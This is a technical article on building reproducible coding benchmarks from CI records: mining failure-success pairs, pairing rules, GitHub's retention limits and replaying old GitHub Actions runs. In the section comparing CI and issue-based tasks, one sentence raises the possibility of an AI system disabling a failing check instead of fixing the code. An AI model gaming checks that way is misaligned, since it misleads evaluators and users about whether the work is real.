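# Building reproducible coding benchmarks from continuous-integration histories

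## What a benchmark built from CI history is

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare tools that find or repair bugs, including AI systems that write code. The tasks often come from real bugs. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 151 collections of software bugs found in issue reports, version histories and continuous-integration records.

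Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and checking a project each time somebody changes it. The CI service records these checks, which in an active project include many failures that a developer later fixed. A benchmark built from CI history is a collection of these failures and their fixes. For each one, the benchmark's creators give an AI system the version that failed, withhold the fix, and ask the system to make the checks pass.

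### One failure and its repair

Suppose a small Python library called Farebox calculates train fares. Its files are in a repository, along with their history, which the program Git records. Each change a developer saves to that history is called a commit and has a unique ID, so anyone can later restore the files as they were at that point. The website GitHub hosts the repository, and GitHub's glossary defines a branch as a parallel version of the repository, where people can work without affecting the main one.

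Farebox uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A file in the repository, called the workflow, lists the checks and the events that trigger them. In Farebox, any new commit triggers the checks, which install the libraries Farebox depends on, verify the code's formatting and run the tests. They run once under Python 3.12 and once under Python 3.13, as two separate jobs. GitHub's documentation defines a job as a set of steps that execute on the same runner, which is a machine provided by either GitHub or the project. A run is one execution of the whole workflow on one commit, and a Farebox run passes only if both jobs pass.

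On Monday a developer opens a branch and commits a new rule that children under six travel free, but writes `age <= 6` instead of `age < 6`. The CI run installs the libraries and passes the formatting check, but a test fails because the function returns a fare of 0 for a six-year-old instead of 2.50. The log records the test's name and both fares below hundreds of lines about downloaded packages. On Tuesday the developer commits a correction that also rewrites a paragraph of the user manual, and the second run passes.

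The two commits form a failure-success pair, which is a commit whose run failed and a later commit on the same branch whose run of the same workflow passed. To make an instance (one benchmark task) from the pair, a builder needs Monday's files, an environment to run them in, the checks, a reference fix, and an oracle, the rule that decides whether somebody else's patch counts as correct. The reference fix is the part of the developer's change that is known to make the checks pass. Here it consists of one deleted character and leaves out the manual.

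The environment is the difficult item on that list, because Monday's result depended on the Python version, the installed libraries and the operating system, and GitHub starts every run on a fresh machine. Builders therefore prefer to keep the environment in a container, which Docker's *What is a container?* describes as an ordinary process that runs in isolation with its own filesystem. The files come from an image, a package that never changes once built, so a container started next month begins with the same files as one started today. The image preserves only those files, so if a Farebox test looks up public holidays on the web, the image doesn't include the server that provides them.

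### Why builders turn to CI records

Before CI was common, people built bug collections by planting bugs in working programs by hand, or by reading a project's bug tracker and looking for the commit that closed each report. Madeiral, Urli and colleagues (2019) objected in *BEARS* that the two main Java collections made from bug trackers, Defects4J and Bugs.jar, together drew on 13 projects, all mature. Their collection, which starts from CI builds, has fewer bugs than either but comes from 72 projects.

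Failed CI jobs are also plentiful. In *BugSwarm*, Tomassi, Dmeiri and colleagues (2019) inspected about 10.2 million jobs from 670 projects on Travis CI, then the most popular CI service for GitHub projects, and a quarter of those jobs had failed. These failures came from mistakes that programmers made while working, and for many of them the history includes the change that ended the failure.

Anyone studying an old bug has to find the right compiler, libraries and operating system for it, which can take longer than the study itself. With CI, the developers have already written the set-up down, because the service needs it to run its checks. This record is less exact than *GitBug-Actions* (Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus, 2024) suggests when it says that CI systems capture developers' environments "precisely". A workflow file is a list of instructions, and if one of them installs the newest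 release of a library, the same file can produce one environment in March and another in September. The outcome of a run can then change although nobody has touched the code. This is called environment drift.

CI records also keep growing, so a benchmark builder can return to collect failures newer than a model's training data. This matters more for AI systems than it did for older repair tools, because a language model's training data may include the fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes probing three frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repair tasks from public GitHub projects. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specifics of the problem statement word for word.

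The advantage lasts only as long as the builder keeps collecting new runs. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) uses runs collected in early 2025 but was published in April 2026, and the fixes were in public repositories all that time. According to *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (GitHub, 2026), GitHub used to keep run records for more than 400 days, but since October 1, 2026 it deletes those of public repositories after at most 90 days, the limit that already applied to logs. New failures keep appearing, but a builder who does not save the runs within that period can no longer get them from GitHub.

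### Re-executable, reproduced, stable

Builders use the word "reproducible" for several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Monday's Farebox run is *re-executable* if the commit still exists, the libraries still install, and any outside service it needs is still available. It is *reproduced* if the new execution ends as the original did, for the same reason. Suppose that a year later a library that Farebox uses has dropped a function, and the program crashes before the first test. The run fails again, but it is not reproduced, because the cause is now the missing function rather than a wrong fare. The task no longer makes sense, since the log given to the AI system still describes the wrong fare.

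*Stability under repetition* means that a run ends the same way every time it is repeated on the same code. A run that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is flaky. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes how developers re-run a suspicious build to find out whether the failure came from their change or from chance.

A run can have one of these properties without the next. The crash over the missing function would recur in every execution, but it is not the original failure. A flaky test may reproduce the failure in the old log on the first attempt and pass on the second. If that test ends up in a benchmark, a useless patch will sometimes get credit for a repair.

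The existing pipelines test for different mixtures of the three:

- Tomassi and colleagues re-run both jobs of a pair and compare the new logs with the originals, including the number of tests that failed and their names. They do this five times. A pair that matches every time is "reproducible" in their terms, and one that matches only sometimes is "flaky". They keep the flaky pairs in the collection, with a label.
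- Madeiral and colleagues want a test failure in the earlier version and none in the later one. This is a looser condition, since the failure need not be the one in the Travis log.
- Saavedra and colleagues run each candidate commit on their own machine, and keep a bug only if five executions give identical test results and the tests also run without internet access. That makes the bug re-executable and stable. Whether the original run on GitHub failed in the same way does not enter into it.

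The last omission does little harm in a plain collection of bugs, because a test failure that the developers' change fixes is a usable bug wherever it occurs. It would matter a great deal in a benchmark that gives the AI system the original log as the problem description.

### How the task differs from an issue-based one

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known coding benchmark, starts instead from issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people file on GitHub. It matches issues with the pull requests that resolved them (a pull request is a set of commits that somebody proposes for the main version), and it contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. In a SWE-bench version of the Farebox story, a customer would write that a six-year-old got a free ticket, and the AI system would receive this complaint and the code.

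The benchmark then runs selected tests to evaluate the patch. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes two groups of tests by their usual names, FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, and they typically come from the developers' pull request. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before the repair and must still pass after it. The AI system does not see either group while it works.

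In the CI form of the task, a log of the failure replaces the issue report. *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) provides a snapshot of the repository at the failed commit and the log of the step that failed. Its software then uploads the proposed patch to GitHub and runs the workflow there. Issues in SWE-bench average 195 words, while the logs in Long Code Arena have a median length of 6,500 characters and an average of 145,000, because a few are enormous.

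The range of failures also differs. Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate that ended in an installation or runtime error, and kept only those in which at least one test went from failing to passing. These rules exclude failures of Farebox's formatting check and clashes between library versions that stop the installation, though both are common in CI. Some CI failures are not very interesting. Bogomolov and colleagues class 35 of their 77 instances as pure formatting problems, which a formatting tool could presumably fix without AI. Another 28 require an understanding of how several files, or the whole project, fit together.

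Muna and colleagues allow the widest range of repairs. A patch in CI-Repair-Bench may change source code, dependency lists, configuration files or the workflow definition, and it counts as correct only if every job in the workflow passes. But the benchmark includes a failure only if the developers changed a Python file between the failing and the passing commit, which excludes failures they fixed in the configuration alone. Muna and colleagues also criticise issue-based benchmarks for assuming that the AI system has information about where the fault lies. This seems too strong for SWE-bench, since in its basic setting the system gets the issue text and the whole codebase and has to find the fault itself. However, unlike a log, an issue is prose written for a human reader.

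CI repairs are larger on average than the repairs in SWE-bench. *RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 10.5 changed files and 240 changed lines per patch for CI-Repair-Bench, compared with 1.7 files and 33 lines for SWE-bench. Size is a poor guide to difficulty here, because a formatting tool can change hundreds of lines in a second. A better reason to expect difficulty is that one failing workflow may contain several problems, with the first hiding the rest. If the installation fails, for example, the tests never start. *RETRACE* reports that 83.7% of instances have more than one type of failure. This seems inconsistent with the original CI-Repair-Bench paper, which counts 893 failure labels across 567 instances. If every instance has at least one label, at most 326 instances (57%) can have more than one. Either the labelling changed between the two papers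 or they count different things.

One advantage of the CI form is that the AI system can know more in advance about the checks its code must pass. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI describes a task whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A CI failure, by contrast, comes from checks that already existed when the commit was made, and the log shows at least the first error. However, a system with permission to edit the workflow could, in principle, disable the check instead of repairing the code.

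### The main pipelines

Among collections made from CI records, only Long Code Arena and CI-Repair-Bench set the task of repairing a CI run. Bears and GitBug-Actions use CI to find bugs and then evaluate patches with the project's test suite, so they are closer to SWE-bench in what they measure. BugSwarm supplies packaged pairs, and its users decide what to do with them.

| Pipeline | Builders | Year | CI service | Languages | Size | Oracle |
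|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugSwarm | Tomassi and colleagues | 2019 | Travis CI | Java, Python | 3,091 pairs of jobs from 160 projects | No set rule for patches; each package can re-run the original job |
| Bears | Madeiral and colleagues | 2019 | Travis CI | Java | 251 bugs from 72 projects | Test suite passes |
| GitBug-Actions | Saavedra and colleagues | 2024 | GitHub Actions, imitated on a local machine | Go in the trial; the tool also supports Java and Python | 21 fixes from 13 repositories | Test suite passes |
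| Long Code Arena, CI repair task | Bogomolov and colleagues | 2024 | GitHub Actions | Python | 77 instances | The failing workflow passes on GitHub |
| CI-Repair-Bench | Muna and colleagues | April 2026 | GitHub Actions | Python | 567 instances from 103 repositories | Every job of the simplified workflow passes on GitHub |

The sizes are not comparable across rows. BugSwarm counts jobs, so a single repair that fixes five failing jobs can appear five times, and its 3,091 pairs of jobs come from 1,837 pairs of builds. The GitBug-Actions row reports a demonstration on one month of commits. In the last row, "simplified" means that the builders removed steps such as publishing a release, and cut down repeated jobs that differ only in operating system or Python version. Farebox would probably lose one of its two jobs this way. By October 2026, CI-Repair-Bench had shrunk slightly and contained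 565 instances from 101 repositories.

### The order of the work

1. Find failure-success pairs in the CI record.
2. Get both versions to execute again.
3. Repeat the executions and remove flaky runs.
4. Check each instance and isolate its reference fix.
5. Count what the filters have discarded.
6. Keep the released instances runnable.

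## Finding failure-success pairs in the CI record

A miner is a program that searches CI records for failure-success pairs. Mining takes little computation compared with the later stages, because the CI service has already stored the result of every run. But the miner must still match each failure to the right success and retrieve the code that ran, which is often no longer in the project's history.

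### BugSwarm's algorithm

Tomassi and colleagues published their miner as a ten-line algorithm that takes a GitHub project's name and returns a list of job pairs. They wrote it for Travis CI, where a run is called a "build".

1. Download the project's whole build history, with the result and configuration of every job.
2. Split the builds into groups, one for each branch or pull request.
3. Sort each group by time.
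4. In each group, pick out every failed build whose next build passed.
5. Find the commits that triggered the two builds, and check that the code is still available.
6. Match each failed job in the first build with the passing job in the second that has the same configuration, such as the same Python version.

The builds must be split into groups because Travis CI keeps all of a project's builds in a single series. Suppose one Farebox developer's build fails at 10:00, and a colleague's build on another branch passes at 10:05. The two builds are adjacent in the series, but nobody has fixed the failure. The groups include the main branch, all side branches, and pull requests that the project never accepted.

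On GitHub Actions, a miner cannot identify runs on a project's main branch by the branch name alone. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository, which can also have a branch called `main`. For a pull request, GitHub records the name of the source branch, so runs on a contributor's `main` look like runs on the project's. Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Red?*, a study of 30.9 million GitHub Actions runs, had to remove such runs before following the history of each project's main branch.

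Job matching comes last because one pair of builds can contain several pairs of jobs. Environment drift or a flaky test can produce a pair of jobs with the same configuration, so Tomassi and colleagues go too far when they write that such a pair arises only from a source code fix and never from a change in the environment.

The algorithm also ignores what the developer changed. Its creators acknowledge that the supposed fix may simply delete the new code or disable the failing test. The miner therefore produces a list of candidates, and later stages have to check which ones contain a repair.

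BugSwarm now mines GitHub Actions as well. It has a separate pair-finding program for each CI service, but they all define a pair as a failed build and the next build on the same branch, if that one passed.

### Recovering the code that ran

When a developer pushes commits (uploads them to GitHub), Travis CI records the ID of the commit it tested. Pull requests are harder because Travis CI merges the latest commit of the pull request with the latest commit of the main branch and runs the checks on the result. Tomassi and colleagues call this temporary commit a "phantom" merge because it later disappears from the Git history.

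To rebuild the temporary merge commit, the miner needs the IDs of both parent commits. Travis CI does not store these IDs separately, but it keeps the temporary commit's message, which contains both. The miner reads the IDs from the message, and a later program repeats the merge.

If the main branch has changed between the failing and the passing build, the two temporary commits differ both in the contributor's work and in everything other people added to the main branch in the meantime. One of those additions may have ended the failure.

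Knowing the IDs does not help if the commits are gone. Many projects squash a pull request when they accept it, which replaces its commits with a single one and drops the failing version from the history. Developers also amend commits, reset branches to an earlier point, and delete branches they have finished with. In Bears, Madeiral and colleagues tried to reproduce 12,355 pairs, and the most common cause of failure, at 40.8% of attempts, was that the tool could not check out the commit or its files.

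GitHub sometimes still offers a zip archive of the files at a commit that is no longer in the repository's history. Tomassi and colleagues fall back on these archives, and the current BugSwarm software labels each pair as "resettable", meaning Git can restore it, or available only as an archive. An archive contains the files without the Git history, which can cause problems for projects whose builds read the version number from Git.

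Even with the archives, Tomassi and colleagues could recover the code for only 35% of the pairs from pull requests, but 89% of those from direct pushes. Pull requests supplied more than half of the pairs they found but only a third of those they could recover. A collection made this way over-represents projects and developers that push straight to a shared branch.

### Three pairing rules

BugSwarm's *next-build rule* accepts a failed build only if the next build on the branch passed. Long Code Arena (Bogomolov et al.) uses much the same rule, where a pair is two consecutive commits.

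In CI-Repair-Bench, Muna and colleagues pair a failing commit with the first later commit on the same branch for which the same workflow passed, however many failures come in between. We call this the *nearest-success rule*.

Saavedra and colleagues look for two patterns in consecutive commits, both of which they take from Bears:

- **Fail, then pass.** The tests fail on the earlier commit and pass on the later one. The later commit changes source code and leaves the tests alone.
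- **Pass, then pass.** Both commits pass. The later one changes source code and tests together, and the old source code fails when somebody runs the new tests on it.

The pass-pass pattern covers cases where a developer fixes a bug and adds a test for it in the same commit. The CI record shows no failure because no test caught the bug before it was fixed. To reveal the bug, Madeiral and colleagues check out the later commit, replace its source files with those of the earlier commit, and run the tests. At least one test must fail. They then restore the later commit completely and run the tests again, and every test must pass.

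The two patterns treat changes to the tests in opposite ways. If a developer changes the tests between a failure and a success, the success may come from those changes rather than a repair to the code. In the pass-pass pattern, however, the new tests are the only evidence of a bug.

Since GitBug-Actions executes every commit itself, it finds out by running the tests what the other miners read from the CI record.

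### Five commits under each rule

Suppose the Farebox branch has a longer history than before. The developer pushes five commits, one at a time, and the workflow again has one job for Python 3.12 and one for Python 3.13.

| Commit | Change | Python 3.12 job | Python 3.13 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting version | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | Corrects the rounding of half fares and adds a test for it | Passes | Passes |
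| 3 | Lets children under six travel free, with a test, but writes `age <= 6`; also imports `cgi`, a module that Python 3.13 no longer includes | Fails: wrong fare | Fails: missing module |
| 4 | Corrects the age limit and renames some functions in the timetable code | Passes | Fails: missing module |
| 5 | Removes the import | Passes | Passes |

The branch contains three repairs: the rounding, the age limit and the import. The runs as a whole go pass, pass, fail, fail, pass.

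Under the next-build rule, the miner finds commits 4 and 5. Only the Python 3.13 job failed on commit 4, so there is one job pair, and the two versions differ only in the deleted import, which makes a small, clean task. But the miner misses the age-limit fix, even though the Python 3.12 job failed on commit 3 and passed on commit 4. It looks for job pairs only between a failed build and a passed one, and commit 4 still counts as failed. Tomassi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

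Applied literally, the nearest-success rule pairs commit 4 with commit 5, as before, and also pairs commit 3 with commit 5. For the pair of 3 and 5, the logs show a wrong fare in one job and a missing module in the other, and the diff contains the two repairs as well as the renamed functions. The two pairs also overlap, so an AI system that can fix the missing module is more likely to solve both.

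GitBug-Actions keeps only the first configuration when a workflow lists several, which here would be Python 3.12. On that version, the results are pass, pass, fail, pass, pass. Commits 3 and 4 fit the fail-pass pattern and yield the age limit, along with the renamed functions. Commits 1 and 2 fit the pass-pass pattern, since the new rounding test fails on the old code. The missing module causes no failure because Python 3.12 still includes it.

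No rule recovers all three repairs as separate tasks, and the next-build rule and GitBug-Actions have no repair in common. The results also depend on how the developer groups commits into pushes, because Travis CI tests only the last commit of a push. Madeiral and colleagues discovered this when some of their pairs turned out to combine unrelated commits. If the Farebox developer had pushed commits 4 and 5 together, the next-build rule would have produced the mixed pair of commits 3 and 5. If the developer had pushed the last three commits together, the record would contain no failure.

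Builds can also finish out of order, and Madeiral and colleagues describe cases in which this made their tool pick the wrong predecessor. A miner should sort builds by commit order as well as by time.

A miner who ignored pass-pass pairs would miss 232 of the 251 bugs in Bears, since only 19 come from a failure followed by a success. Pass-pass pairs produced more bugs because there were far more of them, 11,614 against 741, and each kind yielded a bug in 2% to 3% of cases. The comparison also makes the next-build rule look weaker than it is, because Madeiral and colleagues discard every fail-pass pair in which the tests changed, while Tomassi and colleagues keep them.

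The pass-pass pattern produces many false candidates. When a developer adds a feature and a test for it, the test fails on the old code, so the miner can't distinguish the change from a bug fix. For example, Madeiral and colleagues rejected by hand a pair from a commit with the message "Add new Aquila protocol format". Clean-ups of old code also produced false candidates. Projects sometimes apply one fix to two branches, and the miner then returns the same patch twice.

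Commit messages would not have reliably distinguished these cases. Madeiral and colleagues found a commit labelled "Refactor tests" that appeared to fix a null-pointer error, a common kind of crash in Java. They wrote to the developer, who confirmed that the commit was a bug fix.

Pass-pass pairs are no use for a benchmark about repairing CI runs, because they have no failed run or failure log to give to the AI system. For such a benchmark, the choice between the next-build rule and the nearest-success rule depends on how long failures last.

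### What happens during a failing streak

A failing streak is a series of consecutive failing runs of one workflow, with a success before and after it. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues examined 710,654 of them on the main branches of public GitHub projects, from February to September 2026.

About two thirds of failure streaks consist of a single run, and 12% have four or more. The median streak lasts 1.9 hours, partly because a few workflows fail and recover constantly. When only one random streak is counted per workflow, the median rises to 7.7 hours. One streak in five lasts more than a day, and these streaks make up 91.7% of all the time that workflows spend failing.

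For a streak with one failing run, the next-build rule and the nearest-success rule select the same two runs. In the remaining third of streaks, which have several failing runs, the next-build rule uses only the last one. If the developer repaired the code in several steps, the task then includes only the repairs that remained after that run. The nearest-success rule can start from the first failure, which preserves the whole problem but also includes everything that happened before the recovery.

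Of the streaks with more than one failing run, 62.7% receive new commits before they end. Some of the people committing may not know that the workflow is failing. When a scheduled run fails, GitHub notifies only the author who last changed the schedule, and only if that person has opted in. Three quarters of scheduled streaks longer than a week still receive new commits.

In *RETRACE*, Muna and colleagues report that such a history contains failed repair attempts, edits that were later reversed, and unrelated work. Comparing the first version with the last shows only the net effect. The successful run shows that the changes as a whole pass the checks, but not which of them were needed. Some of the repairs may address failures that are missing from the first log because an earlier error hid them or a developer introduced them during the streak.

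The median instance of CI-Repair-Bench covers three commits, three changed files and 24 changed lines, which a person can read in a few minutes. The maximums across instances are 141 commits, 497 changed files and 14,587 changed lines. The pairing rule determines how many unrelated changes a later stage must separate from the fix.

The streak study probably understates the problem for CI-Repair-Bench. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues left out pull-request runs, but Muna and colleagues describe the benchmark's instances as repairs within pull requests. A contributor still working on a proposal has less reason to make every run pass than a team whose main branch is broken.

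In 41.8% of streaks, the first successful run is on the same commit as the last failing one, so the streak ended without any repair to the repository. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues read the logs of 100 streaks and found that those ending this way had most often failed because of a network problem or an outside service. A new commit doesn't prove a repair either, since the service may have recovered at about the same time.

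Before pairing a failing commit with a later success, it is worth checking whether the failing commit has also passed. Suppose a scheduled run fails on Monday, passes on Tuesday with no new commit, and passes again on Wednesday after somebody edits a comment. A miner that looks only for the nearest later commit that passed will pair Monday's version with Wednesday's and treat the comment edit as the fix.

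Some of the evidence for that check is easy to overlook because GitHub's API lists only the latest attempt at each run. When a developer re-runs a failed run, the new attempt belongs to the same run, so a run that failed and then passed on a second try appears as an ordinary success. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues had to retrieve 204,106 earlier attempts separately. A repair benchmark loses little by leaving these out, because a failure that goes away on a second try gives an AI system nothing to repair. But the earlier attempts also show which workflows tend to fail by chance, and a miner can save them with almost no effort.

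### Early filters

A miner can discard many pairs by checking names and lists of changed files before running any code. Bogomolov and colleagues filter while they download to avoid unnecessary requests to GitHub.

Muna and colleagues filter CI-Repair-Bench by workflow name. They remove workflows with names containing words such as "release", "deployment", "docker" and "dependabot" (GitHub's service for proposing library updates), which suggest that the workflow does something other than check the program. They also remove workflows that update documentation. This is sensible because a failed release may mean only that a password has expired. But names are a rough guide, and a workflow called "docker-tests" may well run the whole test suite inside a container.

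Bogomolov and colleagues filter names for a different purpose, to get fewer failures that are purely about formatting. They reject a run if the name of the workflow, job or failed step contains "lint", "black", "flake8" or "mypy", which refer to tools that check or format Python code. They relax this rule for job names if the run has more than one job. A text match of this kind would also reject a job called "blackbox-tests" but let through a formatting check called "style". The filter did not work very well, since nearly half of the finished instances were still formatting problems. Muna and colleagues keep such failures on purpose, and in their October 2026 count, code formatting is among the failure types in 52% of instances.

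Other filters in Long Code Arena remove runs that may be hard to repeat later. Bogomolov and colleagues drop runs that took more than ten minutes. They also drop any workflow whose file contains the word "token" or "secret", because a copy of the project does not have the original's passwords. That rule must exclude some usable workflows, such as those that need a token only to upload a report after the tests finish.

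Long Code Arena, like CI-Repair-Bench, requires that the developers changed at least one Python file. The rule applies to all the changes between the two versions, not just the fix. If a Farebox developer repairs a failure by correcting a version number in the list of libraries, and the same commit corrects a spelling mistake in a Python comment, the pair qualifies. Bogomolov and colleagues also exclude changes that include anything other than code, documentation and licence files. They reason that a model cannot repair an image or a data file from the material it receives.

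CI-Repair-Bench also has a filter for large changes, which excludes pairs with more than 15 changed files if none of them is a Python file. As Muna and colleagues describe the steps, this filter removes nothing, because an earlier one already excludes every pair without a Python file. It also does not limit the size of changes to Python projects, as the instance with 497 changed files shows. A builder who wants small tasks needs a limit that applies to all pairs, and has to accept that this will remove some real repairs along with the noise.

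### The deadline for mining

All of this has to happen before GitHub deletes the CI record. Until October 2026, GitHub kept workflow results after deleting the logs, so it was still possible to see that a workflow had failed and later recovered. GitHub now deletes both after at most 90 days.

Some projects allow less time than that. According to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*, the owner of a public repository can choose any period from 1 to 90 days. The limit for private repositories is 400 days, but benchmark builders can rarely access them. GitHub applies the same limit to results that a project reports from another company's CI service. Lengthening the period later does not restore what GitHub has already deleted.

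The 90-day retention period starts at the failure, but there is no pair to collect until the success. The miner has almost the full 90 days to collect the pair if the failure lasts two hours, but only 30 if it lasts 60 days. If a project keeps its records for only a week, the first log of any failure that lasts longer is deleted before the failure is fixed. In *Stuck on Red?*, 4.5% of the streaks lasted more than a week.

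This deadline limits which failures the existing benchmarks contain. Bogomolov and colleagues collected their data in December 2023, so all their failures date from October to December of that year. Muna and colleagues considered only repositories with activity in the previous 90 days, partly to ensure there would be logs to download. This favours busy projects, and they also required at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and forks.

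GitBug-Actions can ignore the deadline because it produces its own results. Saavedra and colleagues started their trial in October 2023 on commits from January, whose logs GitHub had long since deleted. But finding suitable projects and processing one month of commits took about 54 hours on a 64-core machine. This method also can't recover the original log, which a builder may need to give to the AI system or compare with a new execution.

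The alternative is to collect continuously. For about two months in 2018, Madeiral and colleagues ran a program that watched Travis CI and picked up builds from any project as they finished, which let them ask the developer about "Refactor tests" on the day of the commit. A miner that runs every few days and immediately saves the log, the workflow file and both versions of the code is safe from GitHub's deadline. It also saves many of the commits before somebody squashes them or deletes the branch, which can happen at any time.

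## Getting an old run to execute again

After mining, a builder has two versions of the code, a workflow file and a log. Executing the run again also requires a machine with the right operating system and tools, and every package and outside service that the workflow uses. Tomassi and colleagues used about 60,000 hours of computing time to mine and replay pairs for BugSwarm, or roughly 19 hours for each pair in the final collection. Most of their attempts failed, so identifying runs that can't be reproduced before executing them saves computing time.

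### What to exclude first

For CI-Repair-Bench, Muna and colleagues went through the workflows that had passed their automatic filters and removed those that could not run faithfully in a public copy of the project. They give these reasons for removal:

- **Secrets.** The job needs passwords or keys from the project's settings, which a copy lacks.
- **Self-hosted runners.** The job ran on the project's own machine, which may have had special hardware or software.
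- **Retired runners.** GitHub withdraws old operating system versions. Even before that, according to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, it provides deprecated ones only "as-is".
- **Restricted infrastructure.** The job needs something that only members of an organisation can reach, such as a private package server.
- **Unsupported outside services.** The job contacts another company's service, which may have closed or may refuse requests from a copy.

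A text search finds most secrets, self-hosted runners and retired runners, because they appear in the workflow file. But a private package server may appear only in a script that the workflow calls, which is presumably one reason Muna and colleagues also checked by hand. If only the last step uses a secret, to publish a release, the builder can delete that step and keep the tests.

Tomassi and colleagues automated their check. Travis CI began running jobs in Docker containers in late 2014, and each such job's log contains timestamps and a machine name that identify the image it used. BugSwarm's filter drops a pair if the log is missing, if a job ran before Travis CI used containers, or if the image is no longer public. This filter and the earlier check for lost commits left 101,265 of the 447,790 pairs.

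### Rebuilding a Travis CI job

Travis CI published both the program that turned a project's configuration into commands and many of the images in which it executed them. BugSwarm uses both:

1. The program, travis-build, converts the configuration file into a shell script, which is a list of commands for the computer to execute in order. BugSwarm edits the script so that it fetches the old commit instead of the newest one.
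2. BugSwarm picks one of Travis CI's public images, using the project's language and the image details in the original log.
3. It restores the code inside the image. For a pull request, it first repeats the temporary merge.
4. It runs the script and saves the output as a new log.

This method requires little guesswork, since the commands and the basic tools come from the same source as the originals. But the image contains only the tools that Travis CI installed for everybody, so the script still has to download the project's own libraries from the internet, and these may have changed or disappeared.

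The method is now of little use for new collections. *ActionsRemaker* (Zhu, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reports that after Travis CI changed its business model, most projects' old logs became unavailable and the public lost access to the images.

### Replaying GitHub Actions on a local machine

GitHub runs jobs in virtual machines, which imitate a complete computer. It offers no program that converts a workflow file into a script, so to replay a job locally, a benchmark builder has to imitate the machine and interpret the workflow.

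The open-source program act reads a workflow file and executes its jobs in Docker containers on the user's own computer, with images that resemble GitHub's machines. GitBug-Actions, by Saavedra and colleagues, searches each project for a workflow that contains a test command, simplifies it, runs it with act and reads the test reports. In a trial on the latest commits of 3,465 Go projects, each with a single test workflow, it obtained test results from 1,626 (46.9%). Local replay therefore failed for more than half the projects, even though the code was current and the workflows were fairly simple.

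Saavedra and colleagues do not break down the causes, but act's known limitations are probably among them. According to the actions-oss documentation, act's default images intentionally leave out many of the tools on GitHub's machines. Some software also fails after installation because a container is not a full virtual machine. For example, Docker does not support systemd, the program that starts background services on most Linux computers. Users who need more tools can use larger images copied from GitHub's machines.

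According to act's *Unsupported functionality*, act does not support service containers, which GitHub can start beside a job to provide, for instance, a database. It also ignores time limits, so a test that hung until GitHub stopped the job would keep running in act. And it ignores the setting that lets a workflow pass when one of its jobs fails, so a replay can fail where the original passed.

In *ComBench*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used act to replay old compilation errors from four large C and C++ projects. A compilation error occurs when a compiler cannot turn source code into an executable program. Their method adds two things that act lacks.

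The first problem is missing software. Li and colleagues start from a public image that resembles GitHub's machine, run a hand-written installation command for each project, and save the result as a second image. They describe the starting images as "version-locked", but their example is tagged `act-latest`. That kind of tag normally moves to each new release, so a builder who wants the same image next year should record its exact ID.

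The other addition identifies the job. Many workflows define a job once with a matrix, a list of settings such as compilers and their versions, and GitHub creates a separate job for each combination. The log shows a readable name such as `build (gcc, 13, mold)`, while act needs the job's ID in the workflow file and the value of each setting. Li and colleagues list all possible jobs, find the one whose name is most similar to the name in the log, and choose the settings that appear in that name. For Farebox, this would turn `tests (3.13)` into the `tests` job with Python 3.13. The method works less well when a project's job names do not contain the settings.

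ActionsRemaker, like BugSwarm, comes from the University of California, Davis. Zhu and colleagues object that act was designed for jobs that have not yet run, whereas a benchmark builder wants to repeat a particular past job. ActionsRemaker therefore takes the old job's ID and collects what GitHub recorded about it.

Many projects specify a label such as `ubuntu-latest` instead of a version number. The label refers to the latest stable Ubuntu image that GitHub provides, so it means different versions in different years. ActionsRemaker reads the original log to find which version the job used. It also gets the pull request number from the log, because GitHub's API does not supply it.

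ActionsRemaker then writes the shell script. Commands that the project's developers wrote themselves can go into the script almost unchanged. Most workflows also use actions, which are ready-made steps from GitHub or other developers for tasks such as installing Java. ActionsRemaker downloads the version of each action listed in the workflow. If the action is a JavaScript program, the script runs it with the same inputs. If it is a bundle of smaller steps, ActionsRemaker converts each step. It also translates conditions, such as "run this step only if the previous one failed", so that the script can evaluate them as it runs. It then puts the script, the code and the actions into a Docker image based on Ubuntu 18.04, 20.04 or 22.04.

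ActionsRemaker cannot handle actions that need secrets or actions that start their own Docker containers, which its creators rule out as a security risk. It also fails for some projects that include other repositories when the old commit survives only as a zip archive.

Saavedra and colleagues preferred act because it is a mature, popular tool and, in their view, much more reliable than an academic prototype. They report no reliability measurements, but the choice suits their purpose. They look for bugs that fail on their own machine, so the Ubuntu version GitHub originally used doesn't matter. If a benchmark gives the AI system the original log, the builder needs the historical details that ActionsRemaker collects. ComBench shows that some of these details can be added to act.

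*Where did we fail?* (Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues, 2026) describes PhantomRun, a more limited tool for embedded software, the software inside devices. PhantomRun extracts the operating system, settings and commands from a project's CI files and turns them into a script and a recipe for a Docker image. It supports GitHub Actions and GitLab CI, a competing service. It runs only the commands needed to compile the program, not the tests.

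### Running on GitHub's own machines

For each instance in CI-Repair-Bench, Muna and colleagues create a separate branch at the failing commit, apply the patch, and run the workflow on GitHub's hosted runners instead of imitating GitHub. Ready-made actions, service containers and background programs therefore work as they do for any other project.

In *RETRACE*, Muna and colleagues point out that many workflows depend on custom actions, services and configurations that are hard to reproduce locally. They also find complete runs too slow and expensive to repeat after every step of a repair. The AI system can therefore run quick local checks as it works, and GitHub runs the complete workflow once at the end.

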